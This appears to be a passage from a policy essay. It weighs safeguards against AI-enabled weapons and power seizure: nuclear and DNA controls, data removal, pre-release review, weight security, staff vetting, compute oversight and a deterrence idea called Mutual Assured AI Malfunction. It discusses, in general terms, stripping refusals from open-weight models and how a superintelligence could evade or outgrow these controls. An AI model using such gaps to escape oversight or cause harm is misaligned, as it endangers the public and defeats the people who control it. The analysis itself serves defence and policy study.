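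### The threat that attracts investors

In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the world has to deal with several threats at once. They support their case for urgency by comparing investment in AI with investment in deadly viruses. Investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into such viruses, and nobody earns tens of millions a year for designing them.

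They ask readers to imagine nuclear power plants that become more profitable as they use more highly enriched uranium, but ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment. In this scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each says it would rather take part than watch.

Heavy investment in AI is a good reason to expect a superintelligence sooner. It also makes malicious developers more dangerous, because they could steal or take over something that other people had paid for. It is a weaker reason to put superintelligence ahead of biological weapons, because investors also put a lot of money into ordinary biotechnology, and a weapon-maker can use many of the same techniques. The money going into AI also pays for the chatbots that might help small actors, so it increases both threats.

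Heavy investment is hard to hide, which helps people trying to prevent a disaster. Governments know which companies are building the most powerful AI and where many of their data centres are, but they often don't know that a terrorist cell exists until it attacks.

### Which threat each safeguard meets

The argument over priorities would matter less if the same precautions worked against both threats. A few of them do.

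| Safeguard | Small actor seeking a weapon | Malicious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding fissile material | Closes the only practical route to a nuclear bomb | Denies the AI one kind of weapon |
| Screening DNA orders | Hinders anyone who has to buy DNA | Hinders an AI that depends on outside suppliers |
| Pandemic defences | Reduce deaths from a disease | Reduce deaths from a disease, but don't prevent conquest |
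| Removing dangerous training data | Makes ordinary AI less helpful | Does little, since a superintelligence might work out what was missing |
| Review before release | Can delay or stop a dangerous model | Misses a model that its owner never releases |
| Protecting model weights | Keeps models behind their makers' filters | Stops thieves but not owners |
| Vetting staff | Catches some insiders in laboratories and nuclear plants | Catches some insiders but not the people in charge |
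| Overseeing large computing clusters | Has almost no effect | Can expose a secret project |

The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, obliges its members to protect civilian nuclear material in use, storage and transport. It doesn't cover material that states keep for military purposes, which makes up a large part of the world's stock. In Bunn's model, good security roughly halved the ten-year risk of an attack.

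The Department of Energy says the American account that pays for much of this work is meant to deny adversaries weapons-usable material, detect nuclear proliferation and defeat attacks. The latest budget request would move money towards defeating attacks. It would cut the programme that secures material and catches smugglers around the world by 26%, to $391 million, and raise spending on counterterrorism and emergency response by 29%, to $686 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that the programme facing the cut still has extra money from 2026, so the cut may do little harm for a year. If it became permanent, it would weaken efforts to stop plots at the stage when they are easiest to stop.

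Screening DNA orders works at a similar stage for biology, when an attacker still has to buy something. A 2024 American framework would have required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen customers and orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Even in its original form, the framework gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen but did not require all of them to.

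Experts in the 2025 epidemic study thought that compulsory screening and other measures would together remove about two-thirds of the risk. But screening does nothing to stop a government laboratory that makes its own DNA, or an insider who already has a dangerous pathogen.

Vaccines, protective equipment and outbreak detection can help whether a disease comes from a terrorist, a state, a laboratory accident, nature or a superintelligence. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025, but left the rules on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines for a later annex. These defences would reduce deaths but not prevent an attack, and they might fail against an AI that kept changing its methods.

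An AI developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

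This result is discouraging for efforts to prevent hacking, but it may not apply to biology. A model that is very good at ordinary programming has most of what it needs to attack software, whereas much of biology consists of experimental facts that a model can't easily deduce. The method is especially valuable for open-weight models, because people who download one can remove its refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never had.

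Government review of AI models before release is formally voluntary in the United States. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

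Review matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. A thirty-day review would be too short to repeat Active Site's laboratory trial, which gave beginners eight weeks, so reviewers would have to rely largely on written tests. And a company or government that wanted to use a superintelligence to seize power wouldn't need to release it.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its plan for AI on controls for older weapons. It compares tracking AI chips to guarding fissile material, and filters in AI products to screening DNA orders. Stealing model weights is more like stealing a bomb design than stealing uranium, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The owner may not notice, and the thief can then make as many copies as there are computers to run them.

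Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. It is unclear how much protection would be adequate for a superintelligence, given that intelligence agencies have failed to keep their own secrets. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets the leading AI companies to inspect each other for weaknesses such as leaks. The size of the prize suggests that such inspections are not yet routine.

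**Staff.** American law requires people who handle the most dangerous pathogens to pass a federal security check, and the government made these checks stricter after the 2001 anthrax letters. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the letters, vetting had failed to stop a trusted scientist in a government laboratory. Vetting may be more useful at AI companies, because an organisation can watch a few hundred people with access to a superintelligence far more closely than a country can watch every biology graduate. Hendrycks and colleagues list insider threats as a problem with no purely technical solution. Vetting also depends on managers, so it would not help if they were the ones planning to seize power.

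**Computing clusters.** Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where advanced AI chips are, and propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building chips that report their location. A 2023 American executive order told owners of very large clusters to report them to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For now, oversight could be quite effective against a secret attempt to build a superintelligence, because a project that costs billions of dollars is hard to hide. It would become less effective as training got cheaper. It also offers little protection against small actors building weapons, who can use an ordinary chatbot or run a model on a modest computer.

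Governments would run most of these safeguards, so the safeguards would do little to restrain a government that was itself the malicious developer. For that case, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already close to this situation.

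The threat could deter a government that wanted to keep its data centres, if its rivals found out about the project in time. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state's most valuable computers could start a war, so the policy might prevent one catastrophe by making another more likely. It also offers little protection against a leader who uses AI to take over only their own country, because foreign governments may not think stopping them is worth a war.
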